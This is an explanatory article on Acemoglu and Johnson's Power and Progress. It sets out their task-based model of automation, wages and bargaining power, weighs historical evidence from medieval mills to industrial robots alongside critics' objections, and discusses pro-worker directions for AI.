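# Acemoglu and Johnson's Power and Progress and the choice over the direction of AI

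## The book's argument about technology, power and wages

*Power and Progress: Our Thousand-Year Struggle Over Technology and Prosperity*, a 2023 book by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is about who gains when technology improves. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new machines have often enriched a few people and left most workers no better off. In their account, pay rose broadly only when technology both created work for people and workers had enough power to claim a share of the proceeds. They expect the same two conditions to determine how artificial intelligence (AI) affects jobs and wages.

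Acemoglu and Johnson came to the subject from research on institutions, meaning the laws, property rights and political arrangements under which an economy runs. In a 2001 paper with James Robinson, they traced today's income gaps between former colonies to the diseases that European settlers met there. Few Europeans settled where death rates were high, and in those places the colonial powers built "extractive" institutions, which took labour and resources from the majority for a narrow elite. Larger settler populations resisted such treatment and won "inclusive" institutions, which protect the property and opportunities of a broad part of society. In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded all three the Nobel prize in economics "for studies of how institutions are formed and affect prosperity". Its announcement, *They have helped us understand differences in prosperity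 between nations* (2024), covers their work on colonies and democratisation and does not assess automation. In his Nobel lecture, published as *Institutions, Technology, and Prosperity* (2025), Acemoglu fits the work on institutions and the work on automation into a single framework.

### The four premises

The argument of the book runs through four premises:

1. Higher productivity does not raise wages automatically.
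2. Societies can choose the direction of technology, that is, which kinds of tools people invent and adopt, as distinct from how fast technology advances.
3. People with power make that choice, guided by their interests and by their ideas of what progress is.
4. Institutions determine who has power, and therefore who gains.

In their opening premise, Acemoglu and Johnson reject what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that when technology improves, output per worker rises and wages follow. In *Power and Progress*, a lecture from the year before the book, Acemoglu and Johnson (2022) find this idea in Adam Smith, in the standard equations of modern economics, and in Silicon Valley, where the investor Reid Hoffman granted that progress might bring "a bad twenty years" but was confident about what would come after. Believers in the bandwagon can accept that workers suffered in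 the early Industrial Revolution. As Acemoglu told Kathryn Zickuhr in *In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu*, the essence of techno-optimism is to regard such hardship as temporary and the later improvement as more or less automatic. He disputes that the improvement is automatic. He and Johnson have not softened on this since, and their research centre made the same case in the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026).

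If gains do not spread by themselves, the direction of technology matters a great deal. In the 2022 lecture, Acemoglu and Johnson point to factories in Germany and Japan that automated quickly but also retrained their workers and gave them new technical jobs, which American manufacturers mostly did not do. The comparison suggests that workers can fare quite differently with the same machines. But it is about how firms adopted machines, and offers little evidence on whether anyone chose which machines to invent.

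Acemoglu's Nobel lecture uses a diagram to explain the link between power and technology. A curve shows the combinations of welfare that a society can give to two groups, rich and poor, with the technologies and institutions open to it. Weaker unions move the society along the curve, towards the rich, while new technology can shift or tilt the curve itself. Acemoglu interprets the rise in American inequality since about 1980 as the first kind of change leading to the second: firms gained bargaining power over workers, and then innovators and managers directed digital technology towards replacing less skilled staff, which tilted the curve further.

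Elites may also prefer a poorer society. A ruling group will resist a better technology if the profits would go to others and it has no way of taxing them, or if the newly rich might push it out of office. So institutions affect a society's total income as well as how that income is divided.

### How output can rise while pay falls

The economic model behind the opening premise comes from Acemoglu's work with Pascual Restrepo. Their paper *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) describes production as a collection of tasks. Making and selling a shirt, for example, involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving, dyeing, keeping the accounts and finding customers. Firms assign each task to people or to capital, which includes software as well as machinery. Automation means that capital takes over tasks that people used to do. New tasks are work for people that a technology creates, such as database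 design.

Total pay then follows from a simple identity:

**total wages = output × labour share**

The labour share is the part of output, measured as value added, that goes to workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo arrange tasks on a scale from N − 1 to N, with the tasks that suit people best at the top. Capital does the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. The labour share also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers shift from one task to another when relative costs change. In the simplest case, where the elasticity is 1, each task takes a fixed fraction of total spending whatever its price, and the labour share equals the fraction of tasks that people do, N − I.

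Automation raises I, which lowers the labour share. New tasks raise N. Because the scale always has a length of one, each new task at the top replaces an automated task at the bottom, so the fraction of tasks done by people grows. If the elasticity is not 1, the labour share also depends on the prices of labour and capital, but automation still lowers it and new tasks still raise it.

To see what this means for pay, suppose that 100 workers produce an output of 100 and do 70 per cent of the tasks. The labour share is 0.70, so each worker earns 0.70. Employment stays at 100 in every case below, so the whole effect falls on wages. In a real economy, part of it would appear as jobs lost or gained.

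| Invented case | Output | Labour share | Total wages | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.70 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Automation, output up 5% | 105 | 0.60 | 63 | 0.63 |
| Automation, output up 16.7% | 116.7 | 0.60 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Automation, output up 25% | 125 | 0.60 | 75 | 0.75 |
| New tasks, output up 5% | 105 | 0.75 | 78.75 | 0.79 |

When automation cuts the labour share from 0.70 to 0.60, output has to grow by about 16.7 per cent (0.70 divided by 0.60, less one) for workers to earn as much as before. If output grows by more than that, workers gain, but always proportionally less than output does. New tasks that raise output by only 5 per cent leave each worker with 0.79, more than workers get from automation that raises output by a quarter.

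In the 2022 lecture, Acemoglu and Johnson give a formula for the gain in output from automating a task, which depends on how much more cheaply a machine does the task than a person would. For the invented economy, with its stock of capital fixed, the formula implies that wages break even only if machines do the newly automated tasks for a little over a fifth of what people would cost. Machines that are about 40 per cent cheaper than people produce the 5 per cent case, in which pay falls by a tenth even though any employer would be glad to buy the machines.

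"So-so automation" displaces workers but raises productivity only a little. The standard example from Acemoglu and Johnson (2023), in *Power and Progress*, a set of slides on the book, is the self-checkout till, which hands the cashier's work to the customer. The productivity gain is especially likely to be modest where the displaced workers were low-paid and the machine is only slightly better than they were, and automation may then reduce the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore argue, contrary to a common fear, that "brilliant" machines are less threatening, because they raise output enough to create demand for labour elsewhere. That demand can come from the automating industry, if lower prices attract so many customers that it hires more people for the remaining tasks, or from other industries whose products are used with the cheaper good. Mechanical spinning, for example,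 created work for handloom weavers for a time.

Economists often describe this using average productivity, which is output per worker, and marginal productivity, which is the extra output from one more worker. Marginal productivity sets the wage when employers compete freely for staff. In the example, automation that raises output by 5 per cent lifts average productivity from 1.00 to 1.05 but lowers marginal productivity from 0.70 to 0.63. Many textbook models rule out this divergence because they use the Cobb-Douglas production function, usually with a constant labour share, which makes the two measures move in step. In the task model, automation changes the labour share, so the two measures can diverge.

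Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, accept a point that favours the optimists. Average and marginal productivity also rise together when production has constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output) and the cost of capital stays constant as firms demand more of it. If savers keep supplying cheap capital for long enough, wages may well recover, but the recovery can be so slow that some workers retire before it comes. The paper cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who note that by many estimates British wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity in the Industrial Revolution.

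Bargaining power affects wages because employers do not always have to pay workers their marginal product. A serf or a slave cannot leave for a better offer, so a landowner can keep the whole gain from a better plough. In a modern firm, managers and staff divide what the business earns above the minimum needed to keep both sides in it. If the staff have little bargaining power, most of a productivity gain goes to the owners. Cameras and tracking software can shift that division further in the owners' favour without adding much to output.

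Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire found a case in which the division of income changed without a gain in productivity. Five years after a manager with a business-school education took charge, wages were 6.7 per cent lower in the American firms they studied, and hourly wages were 2.8 per cent lower in the Danish ones. Firms that appoint such managers may differ from others in ways that a study of this kind cannot fully account for. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that productivity alone sets pay.

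### Power as force and as persuasion

Acemoglu and Johnson define power as the ability of a person or group "to achieve explicit or implicit objectives", and add that if two people want the same loaf of bread, power determines who gets it. Power takes two forms, coercion and persuasion. Medieval lords used coercion to take the extra grain that better mills made possible, and American slaveholders used it to take the profits of the cotton gin. A person who can persuade investors, officials and the public that a technology serves the common good may get to decide what a whole society builds. In their own summary of *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson stress prestige and charisma, and write that "a few individuals, one way or the other, can tip the balance", a thought they admit is unusual for economists.

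Their main example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat behind the Suez Canal. The fame Suez brought him allowed him to raise money for a second canal, across Panama. He insisted on building it like the first, at sea level and without locks. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, names that decision as the central cause of the project's failure, because the Panama route, unlike Suez, did not run through flat desert. The slides on the book attribute 22,000 deaths to his hubris. Investors bought shares voluntarily because they believed in his vision, and his earlier success made it harder for engineers with a better plan to get a hearing.

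Acemoglu and Johnson, who would prefer machines that are useful to people, see a modern counterpart in technology leaders who want machines to match people at as many tasks as possible. In the Nobel lecture, Acemoglu distinguishes between powerful groups that simply pursue their own interest and those that follow a mistaken vision. A self-interested group will usually take more of the gains for itself without shrinking the total. A group with a mistaken vision can shrink the total as well, for instance by automating tasks that people would still do more productively. The Panama story illustrates the second case, because Lesseps's investors lost their money along with everyone else.

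The economics blogger Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, finds the definition of power close to circular. If power is whatever decides who gets the loaf, then any outcome can be attributed to power, and doing so explains nothing. The criticism is fair to the definition alone, but the framework in Acemoglu's Nobel lecture is less vulnerable to it because it identifies sources of power that one can observe before the outcome. Political institutions give some people formal power, and the distribution of resources gives some people informal power, such as the means to organise or to sway legislators. Together they shape economic rules, which affect who gets what in the next period. Historians can establish without wage data that fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and that workers lacked a legal right to bargain collectively.

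This only partly rescues the argument about persuasion. Smith points out that Acemoglu and Johnson attribute much of an idea's success to luck, so they can identify a winning vision only after it has won. He also objects to putting success in open debate in the same category as slavery. The difference matters in practice because legal rights can protect people from force, while the remedy for a bad argument is presumably a better one. The least supported part of the book's argument is the larger claim that a few technologists persuaded American society to adopt the wrong kind of computing. The study of business-school managers shows that researchers can sometimes measure how a set of ideas affects pay, but no comparable evidence exists for this claim.

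Smith objects that Acemoglu and Johnson call the Panama Canal a colossal failure without mentioning that Panamanians now live much better than their Central American neighbours, which he credits to the canal. He is right that this makes it a bad example of a technology that failed to spread prosperity. It is still a good example of a disastrous vision, because the canal that made money was a different one, built with locks and finished by the Americans in 1914. Panama's gains are also partly due to politics, since it took full control of the canal only at the end of 1999, under a treaty.

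Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, objects instead that the book is unoriginal. In *Economists Being Economists*, his review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, he notes that the novelist Thomas Pynchon had made the essential point in a 1984 essay: everyone in Luddite England could see what machines were doing to wages once they belonged to men who did not work. The charge is fair but barely weakens the book, because Pynchon's essay has no break-even condition, and without one nobody can explain why some waves of automation raised wages. William Janeway, in Project Syndicate's *The Political Economy of Technology*, finds the book distinctive because of its authors' profession, and an old complaint about machines carries a different weight when two MIT economists make it.

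Sarewitz's stronger objection is to the word "choice". He argues that saying an outcome was not inevitable is a truism, and does not show that any particular alternative was within reach. He adds that in the book's own history, firms adopted worker-friendly technology when scarce labour and organised workers left them little alternative, and he asks where the choice was in that. The objection succeeds against Acemoglu and Johnson's writing for general readers, which can make it sound as if a society simply selects its technologies. It has less force against the formal version in the Nobel lecture, where the mix of technologies results from costs, subsidies and researchers' beliefs. There, saying that the mix could have been different means only that different laws, prices or beliefs would have led to different machines, which is a modest and testable claim. How strongly invention responds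 to such pressures is an empirical question that cannot be settled from the model alone.

Three rival positions recur in the rest of the debate. Defenders of free markets would leave the direction of technology to entrepreneurs and their customers, and they object to state oversight. Reason's *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress* takes this position. Smith doubts that anyone can steer innovation, because neither inventors nor economists can tell in advance whether a new technology will create more tasks than it removes. Sarewitz shares the left's complaint that Acemoglu and Johnson stop short of confronting the power of large corporations. These critics argue that unless that power is confronted, workers' share of the gains will stay much as it is.

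## The historical evidence, from medieval mills to industrial robots

Acemoglu and Johnson support their argument with about a thousand years of history. In each period they look for the same two conditions, one about technology and one about workers' power. Other scholars attribute much of this history to population growth, slow productivity growth or competition among workers.

### Medieval mills

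Acemoglu and Johnson list better ploughs, smarter crop rotation, more horses and improved mills among the advances that brought medieval peasants almost nothing. The Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of 1086, records 6,082 watermills in England. *Industrial Energy from Water-Mills in the European Economy, Fifth to Eighteenth Centuries* (Munro 2002) gives one estimate that even an early medieval mill supplied about two horsepower, enough to free 30 to 60 people from grinding grain by hand.

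Lords and abbeys took much of this saving through a local monopoly. They owned the mills, required their tenants to use them, and kept part of the grain as a fee. According to the monk Jocelin of Brakelond, a dean named Herbert built a windmill for his own grain at Bury St Edmunds in the late twelfth century. Herbert argued that the wind was free to everyone. Samson, the abbot, replied that the townspeople would take their corn there and the abbey's mills would suffer, and he ordered the windmill destroyed. Herbert had it pulled down before the abbot's men arrived.

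Landlords' power may also have affected which mills people built. Historians cited by Munro believe that English landlords favoured the vertical water wheel because it was more powerful and suited a monopoly. Simpler horizontal wheels disappeared from England but survived in Italy, southern France and Spain, where landlords were weaker. The contrast supports the book's claim that power influences the direction of technology, although these regions also differed in terrain and rivers.

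Population growth is the main alternative explanation for the peasants' poverty. Better farming feeds more people, but when land is scarce each extra worker adds less to the harvest, so living standards fall back even if no lord takes the surplus. England's population grew quickly in the two centuries after Domesday. The Black Death of 1348–49 killed between a third and a half of the population, and wages rose over the following decades, although lords still owned the mills and Parliament had passed laws to hold pay down. In much of eastern Europe, however, lords responded to scarce labour by tightening serfdom. Population therefore explains the timing of changes in English wages better than the mill monopolies do, but peasants' gains from scarce labour still depended on how far lords could coerce them.

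### Cotton weavers and the power loom

Machines transformed the British cotton industry in two stages, starting with spinning. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, power-assisted machines had cut this to 300 hours, according to figures Acemoglu and Johnson collect. Abundant, cheap yarn created work for weavers, who used handlooms at home. In their best years, between about 1780 and 1800, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

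Handloom weavers then lost most of what they had gained:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Their weekly pay | Factory workers' weekly pay | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 pence | 121 pence | Very few |
| 1813 | 212,000 | – | – | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 pence | 124 pence | 14,150 |
| 1833 | 213,000 | – | – | At least 100,000 |

Adjusted for prices, handloom weavers' pay fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse mainly to the power loom, but the fall began before there were many power looms. The rate for weaving a piece of muslin at Bolton, near Manchester, began falling around 1800. Weekly earnings peaked later, at 276 pence in 1805, according to the series that the economic historian Nicholas Crafts uses in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020). In 1807 more than 130,000 people signed a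 petition for a minimum wage, according to Spartacus Educational's *Handloom Weavers*.

In that decade a power loom worked hardly faster than a handloom. If that was still roughly true in 1813, the country's 2,400 power looms did about as much work as 1 percent of its weavers. Yet Acemoglu and Johnson's industry-wide averages imply that handloom pay had dropped to about 165 pence by 1815, so roughly half of the fall between 1806 and 1820 had already happened.

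Power looms can explain more of the later decline. By the mid-1820s they were up to seven and a half times as fast as handlooms. At that speed, the 14,150 power looms in use in 1820 would have done the work of about 106,000 handloom weavers, though the looms of that year were probably slower. Weavers' pay kept falling, to 75 pence in 1830.

Easy entry into the trade better explains the early years. Weaving plain cotton was quick to learn, and a family could start at home with little money. The local history site Cottontown says high wages attracted so many people to the easily woven cloths that the weavers' status fell. Their numbers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820, and kept rising for years after pay began to fall. If machines had been the main cause from the start, one would expect fewer newcomers. The number of weavers shrank only in the 1830s and 1840s, to 53,000 by 1847. Cheap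 labour may even have slowed the adoption of machines. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, says power-woven cloth was somewhat more expensive than handloom cloth and that its main advantage was reliable delivery.

Still, the case is strong evidence against the productivity bandwagon. Average pay across the cotton industry, including the factories, fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 108 in 1820 while productivity rose sharply. Weavers had few other jobs to move to, since power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820. Factory owners reportedly agreed not to hire workers who had left another local employer. The historian E. P. Thompson emphasised that factory work also took away weavers' control over their hours and the chance to work together as a family. The evidence fits the book's claim about workers without bargaining power better than its claim about automation,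 at least before 1815.

### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, changed his mind about machinery. In 1817 the economist John Barton wrote to him that machines could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo rejected the argument, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce that demand. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* and said that his opinions had changed considerably.

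In the chapter, Ricardo imagines an employer who spends £13,000 a year supporting workers and earns £2,000 in profit. For one year, half the workers build a machine instead of producing food and other necessaries. The employer ends the year with a machine and the usual £2,000 profit, but with only £5,500 to support workers the next year, so many of them lose their jobs. This happens even if the machine works, and the employer has no reason to avoid these job losses.

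Acemoglu and Johnson think that the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and served on a committee on poor relief. That August, cavalry charged a crowd of about 60,000 people demanding political reform in Manchester and killed up to 18 of them, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*. But nobody has found a document in which Ricardo credits the power loom, and his example resembles Barton's earlier argument. Ricardo still opposed discouraging machinery, and some historians, including Joel Mokyr, believe he expected higher savings to restore the demand for labour in the long run.

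### British wages and slow productivity growth

The cotton industry was only one part of the economy, so its workers' losses could have coincided with gains elsewhere. Economic historians disagree about how much British workers gained overall:

| Estimate | Rise in real earnings, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Robert Allen | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

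Output per worker rose by about 38 per cent over the same period. Workers received much less than a proportional share of the gains on Feinstein's or Allen's figures, but more on Clark's. Feinstein and Clark largely agree about money wages but disagree about prices after 1815, especially the price of bread, which took up a large part of a worker's budget. Clark estimates bread prices from wheat prices because he suspects that the quality of bread declined. Allen uses recorded prices for a loaf whose quality the law fixed. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index, with good reason, since it relies on prices people actually paid.

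National averages also hide a regional divide. Morgan Kelly and colleagues, in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023), find that real wages rose sharply in the industrialising north and fell in the once prosperous south. Using farm wages adjusted for population shifts between counties, they estimate that real wages nationally rose only 8 per cent between 1770 and 1833 with Allen's prices, or 13 per cent with Clark's. The regional pattern complicates the book's argument, because workers did best in the part of the country that adopted the new machines, even though Lancashire's weavers were among the losers.

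Crafts argues instead that wages rose slowly because there was little extra output to share. Using Allen's wage series and newer estimates of national output, he finds that real earnings rose by 11.6 per cent and output per worker by 15.9 per cent between 1770 and 1820. The famous inventions affected only a few industries at first. Steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830.

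The gap between output per worker and real earnings widened after 1820. By 1840 output per worker was 43.9 per cent above its 1770 level, while real earnings, which measure what workers could buy with their wages, were only 27.1 per cent higher. Crafts also compares wages with the prices of British products to show what labour cost employers. By that measure, wages had risen by 39.8 per cent, nearly as much as output per worker. Exports such as cotton goods had become much cheaper relative to food and the other things workers bought, so foreign customers received part of the benefit of higher productivity.

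On Crafts's figures, labour's share of national income was 61.0 per cent in 1770, 55.8 per cent in 1800 and 60.2 per cent in 1860. Profits took a growing share, but mostly at the expense of landowners. In the task model, labour's share falls when automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, but Crafts finds no lasting fall. He accepts that mechanisation devastated the handloom weavers but points to new work elsewhere, citing the growth of the lower middle class from 8.6 per cent of families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. Acemoglu and Johnson date the widespread creation of new tasks to after about 1850, which looks too late on this evidence. However, Crafts's result depends on a reconstruction of national income from patchy records, and Allen's earlier estimates had labour's share falling to 44.4 per cent by 1860.

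Population growth also held wages down. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, estimate that the English economy could absorb population growth of 0.4 per cent a year before 1760, and 1.5 per cent afterwards, without a fall in wages. But earlier marriage and fewer deaths from epidemics pushed actual growth up to the higher limit. In their model, without those population shocks, real wages would have risen by 1.15 per cent a year between 1780 and 1840 instead of 0.15 per cent, and so nearly doubled. The simulation assumes that a smaller population would have produced the same inventions, and Crafts and Mills advise against treating its result as a confident prediction.

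Together these studies weaken the claim that machines and powerful employers kept British wages down. They do not show that productivity gains raised pay for workers generally, as the "productivity bandwagon" implies, since hundreds of thousands of weavers saw their pay collapse. But slow productivity growth and a rising population explain most of the weak wage growth for the average worker before 1820.

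Noah Smith, in his Noahpinion review, adds a comparison with modern Asia. Clothing was China's largest export category in 1995, and Chinese garment workers' pay rose sharply while they worked with later versions of the British machines. Bangladesh also specialized in garments, and incomes there have tripled since 1990. The comparison is imperfect because people still do most of the sewing in a garment factory, so the industry creates many jobs even where machines weave the cloth. That supports the book's claim about technology but not its claim about power, since Chinese workers had neither independent unions nor competitive elections, and their wages still rose when factories needed more of them.

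### Shared gains after 1850 and after 1945

In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, both conditions improved in the second half of the nineteenth century. Railways created well-paid jobs, partly because managers could not easily watch staff spread along a line and paid them more to secure good work. Railways also increased demand in the industries that supplied and used them. Production with interchangeable parts came from America, where employers had developed it because skilled workers were scarce. A superintendent at Samuel Colt's gun factory said the method cut the labour required by about half but needed "first-class labour". More men gained the vote, and in 1871 Parliament formally recognised trade unions.

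The timing is again a problem. In the wage series Crafts uses, real earnings rose by 17 per cent between 1840 and 1850, two decades before unions gained recognition. Productivity growth had picked up by then, and the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 allowed cheaper food imports. The repeal was a political decision that helped workers, though factory owners had campaigned for it too.

Smith objects that Acemoglu and Johnson sort technologies into good and bad after seeing what happened to wages. The telegraph created work for operators but took it from messengers, and electricity replaced people in many tasks. The objection is largely fair for the nineteenth century, because nobody has counted the tasks each technology created and removed.

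It is also hard to know what else could have happened. The economist Bruno Caprettini (2023), in *D. Acemoglu and S. Johnson, Power and Progress*, thinks societies can probably choose between several technological paths. But he notes that the book mostly describes the paths they took, and he would have liked more cases in which people debated a technology and decided how far to go, such as eugenics, gene editing and the space programme. Without such cases, a reader cannot tell whether British industrialists could have profitably built more worker-friendly machines in 1800.

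The evidence is stronger for the United States after 1945. Output grew unusually fast, and the wages of less skilled workers grew at least as fast as those at the top. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute this to new tasks for factory and office workers and to the New Deal of the 1930s, which had strengthened organised labour. Some unions, including those at General Motors, bargained over how firms introduced machines.

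In a 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo try to measure the balance between automation and new tasks. They take changes in each industry's labour share, subtract the part explained by changes in wages and the cost of capital, and count the remaining falls as displacement by automation and the remaining rises as the effect of new tasks. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70 per cent a year while the effect of new tasks fell to 0.35 per cent.

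These estimates fit the book's account closely, and they correlate with separate measures of automation and new tasks. But weaker unions or firms with more power to raise prices would also lower the labour share and show up as displacement, so the method cannot cleanly separate the book's two conditions. Other changes favoured less skilled workers after the war, including a rapid expansion of education and little competition from foreign factories.

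### Robots and wages since 1980

Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2020 study of industrial robots comes closer to isolating the effect of a single technology. They compared 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Because a local boom or slump might affect both robot purchases and jobs, they predicted each area's exposure from the industries it already had and from how quickly those industries adopted robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States. Employment and wages grew more slowly in the more exposed areas, even when they excluded the most exposed ones. After allowing for trade between areas, they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. The losses fell mainly on the lower 70 per cent of earners.

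However, robots are a small part of digital technology. Smith points out that in the same study, areas whose employers invested more in information technology generally saw no harm to employment or wages, or even saw gains. This finding undermines the use of the robot results as evidence against computers in general.

Studies of individual firms often find that firms that adopt robots also add jobs. *Robots and Firms* (2021), by Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, found that adopting robots raised Spanish manufacturers' output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and their employment by about 10 per cent, while firms that did not adopt them lost jobs. In France, Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found that robot adopters expanded while their competitors shrank, and that employment in the industry as a whole fell.

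Both kinds of result can be right because a firm with robots can cut its prices and take customers from its rivals. Suppose it grows from 100 workers to 110 while its rivals shrink from 300 to 270. A study of the adopting firm finds a gain of 10 jobs, while a study of the whole area finds a net loss of 20. Firms that are already growing may also be more likely to buy robots, which would make robots look better for employment than they are. But Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found no such overall loss in Germany, where new service jobs offset the manufacturing jobs lost to robots.

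Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 study extends the analysis from robots to automation in general, and from places to groups of people. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and place of birth, and estimated how much of each group's work automation had taken over since 1980. The estimate was high for groups whose members had specialised in routine jobs in industries that automated quickly. These groups' wages fell behind, and some fell in real terms. They estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016.

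This is the best evidence for the book's account of the recent past, but it covers only differences between groups, so it would miss a benefit that reached every group equally, such as cheaper goods. It also leaves out much of the rise in the very highest incomes. Slow productivity growth, which accounts for much of the early British record, can explain why growth in average American pay was disappointing in these decades, but not why some groups did so much worse than others.

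Knowable Magazine reports that between 1981 and 2021, income before taxes and assistance rose by 165 per cent after inflation in the top fifth of American households and by 38 per cent in the bottom fifth. These figures include investment income and depend on how many people in a household work, so wages alone cannot explain the whole gap.

David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that after the pandemic, pay rose fastest for the lowest-paid workers, reversing roughly a third of the increase since 1980 in the gap between high and low earners. They attribute this to a tight labour market, in which low-paid workers could easily leave for a better offer. Union membership stayed near a tenth of the workforce, and no new technology had suddenly favoured these workers. By 2025 hiring had slowed, and pay was again growing more slowly for the lowest-paid workers than for the highest-paid.

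## Whether AI offers a choice between replacing workers and extending their abilities

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that AI developers have a practical alternative to replacing workers, although the historical record leaves it unclear whether British mill owners had an alternative to the machines they bought. In their 2023 book, they describe an industry that pursues human parity, meaning machines that do a task as well as a person. They think this is a poor goal because people are already good at many of these tasks, which require judgement, social skill and knowledge of the situation. A machine that roughly matches them is so-so automation, because it displaces the worker but saves the employer little. In a talk that autumn, reported in MIT's *Who will benefit from AI?* (2023), Acemoglu warned that AI was also increasing surveillance and concentrating political power.

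Surveillance affects pay as well as privacy, because an employer who can watch staff every minute has less reason than the Victorian railways had to motivate them with good pay. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, describe how the call-centre company Teleperformance uses AI to watch employees in Colombia through cameras in their homes. The software logs people as idle if they stop typing or moving the mouse, and sends managers a screenshot if it detects someone eating at the desk or looking at a phone.

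### Machine usefulness

Acemoglu and Johnson propose "machine usefulness" as a better goal, which means judging machines by how much they help people. A useful machine may make workers better at their current tasks or create new tasks for them. It may also give people better information for decisions, or a platform for trade and cooperation.

Two of the book's examples involve ordinary mobile phones. Fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala used to land their catch without knowing prices at other beaches, so some threw fish away while buyers a few miles off went without. Phone coverage reached the coast between 1997 and 2001, which let them call ahead from their boats. The economist Robert Jensen found that waste almost disappeared, fishermen's profits rose by about 8 per cent and consumers paid about 4 per cent less. In Kenya, M-Pesa has let people without bank accounts send money by phone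 since 2007. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimate that it lifted 2 per cent of Kenyan households out of poverty.

Neither case involves AI, but both show that a machine can help poor people a great deal without imitating human workers. They are weaker evidence about wages, because the fishermen sold their own catch and so kept the gain. If an employee gets better information, the employer may keep the gain.

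The distinction between replacing workers and extending their abilities is older than *Power and Progress*. Around 1950 the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that automatic machines would compete with workers much as slave labour does. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, also at MIT, hoped that "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly". The engineer Douglas Engelbart set out to build computers that would augment human intellect, and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, clickable links and shared on-screen editing. His career is good evidence that engineers can deliberately make computers more useful to people. But that aim did not determine what happened to jobs, since word processors helped people who wrote and also nearly eliminated typing pools.

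### Five kinds of technological change

In February 2026 Acemoglu and Johnson, writing with the MIT labour economist David Autor, replaced the broad idea of usefulness with a narrower definition. They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". Expertise here means the know-how for a particular task, and it earns high pay only if the task is valuable and few people can do it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep people from colliding, but in the United States the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn the crossing guard's job within three days, while a controller needs years of training.

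Acemoglu and colleagues then sort technologies into five kinds:

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper instead of a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
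| New task-creating | Fibre optics, which need new installation skills | Up | Up | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling | Fingertip oximeter that replaces a laboratory blood test | Up for newcomers, perhaps down for experts | Up or down | Ambiguous |

Better tools can hurt the people who use them by lowering the price of their work. If electricians can install cable twice as fast but customers buy only a little more of it, the price falls and electricians may earn less. New tasks avoid this problem by creating demand for new kinds of expertise. Autor and colleagues estimated that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialties that had appeared since 1940.

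New jobs do not always require new expertise, however. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but people could learn the work quickly and the pay was low.

The paper's main illustration is aircraft maintenance, which employed 161,000 certified mechanics and technicians in the United States in 2024 at a median pay of $79,000. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for them:

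- **The Automator** uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through a repair. Airlines would stop paying for certified skill, so technicians' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them.
- **The Assistant** works with a trained technician. It reads diagnostic data and photographs, recommends tests, fills in paperwork and generates practice cases. Technicians could tackle rare faults, but juniors could also compete for work that airlines once reserved for senior staff.
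- **Liftoff** trains aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does this work yet, so the newcomers take nothing from existing experts.

Liftoff is the only example that is pro-worker without reservation, but that is because of the industry it serves. The growing space industry creates the new tasks, and the AI only helps people learn them. The same training tool in an established trade would count as expertise-levelling.

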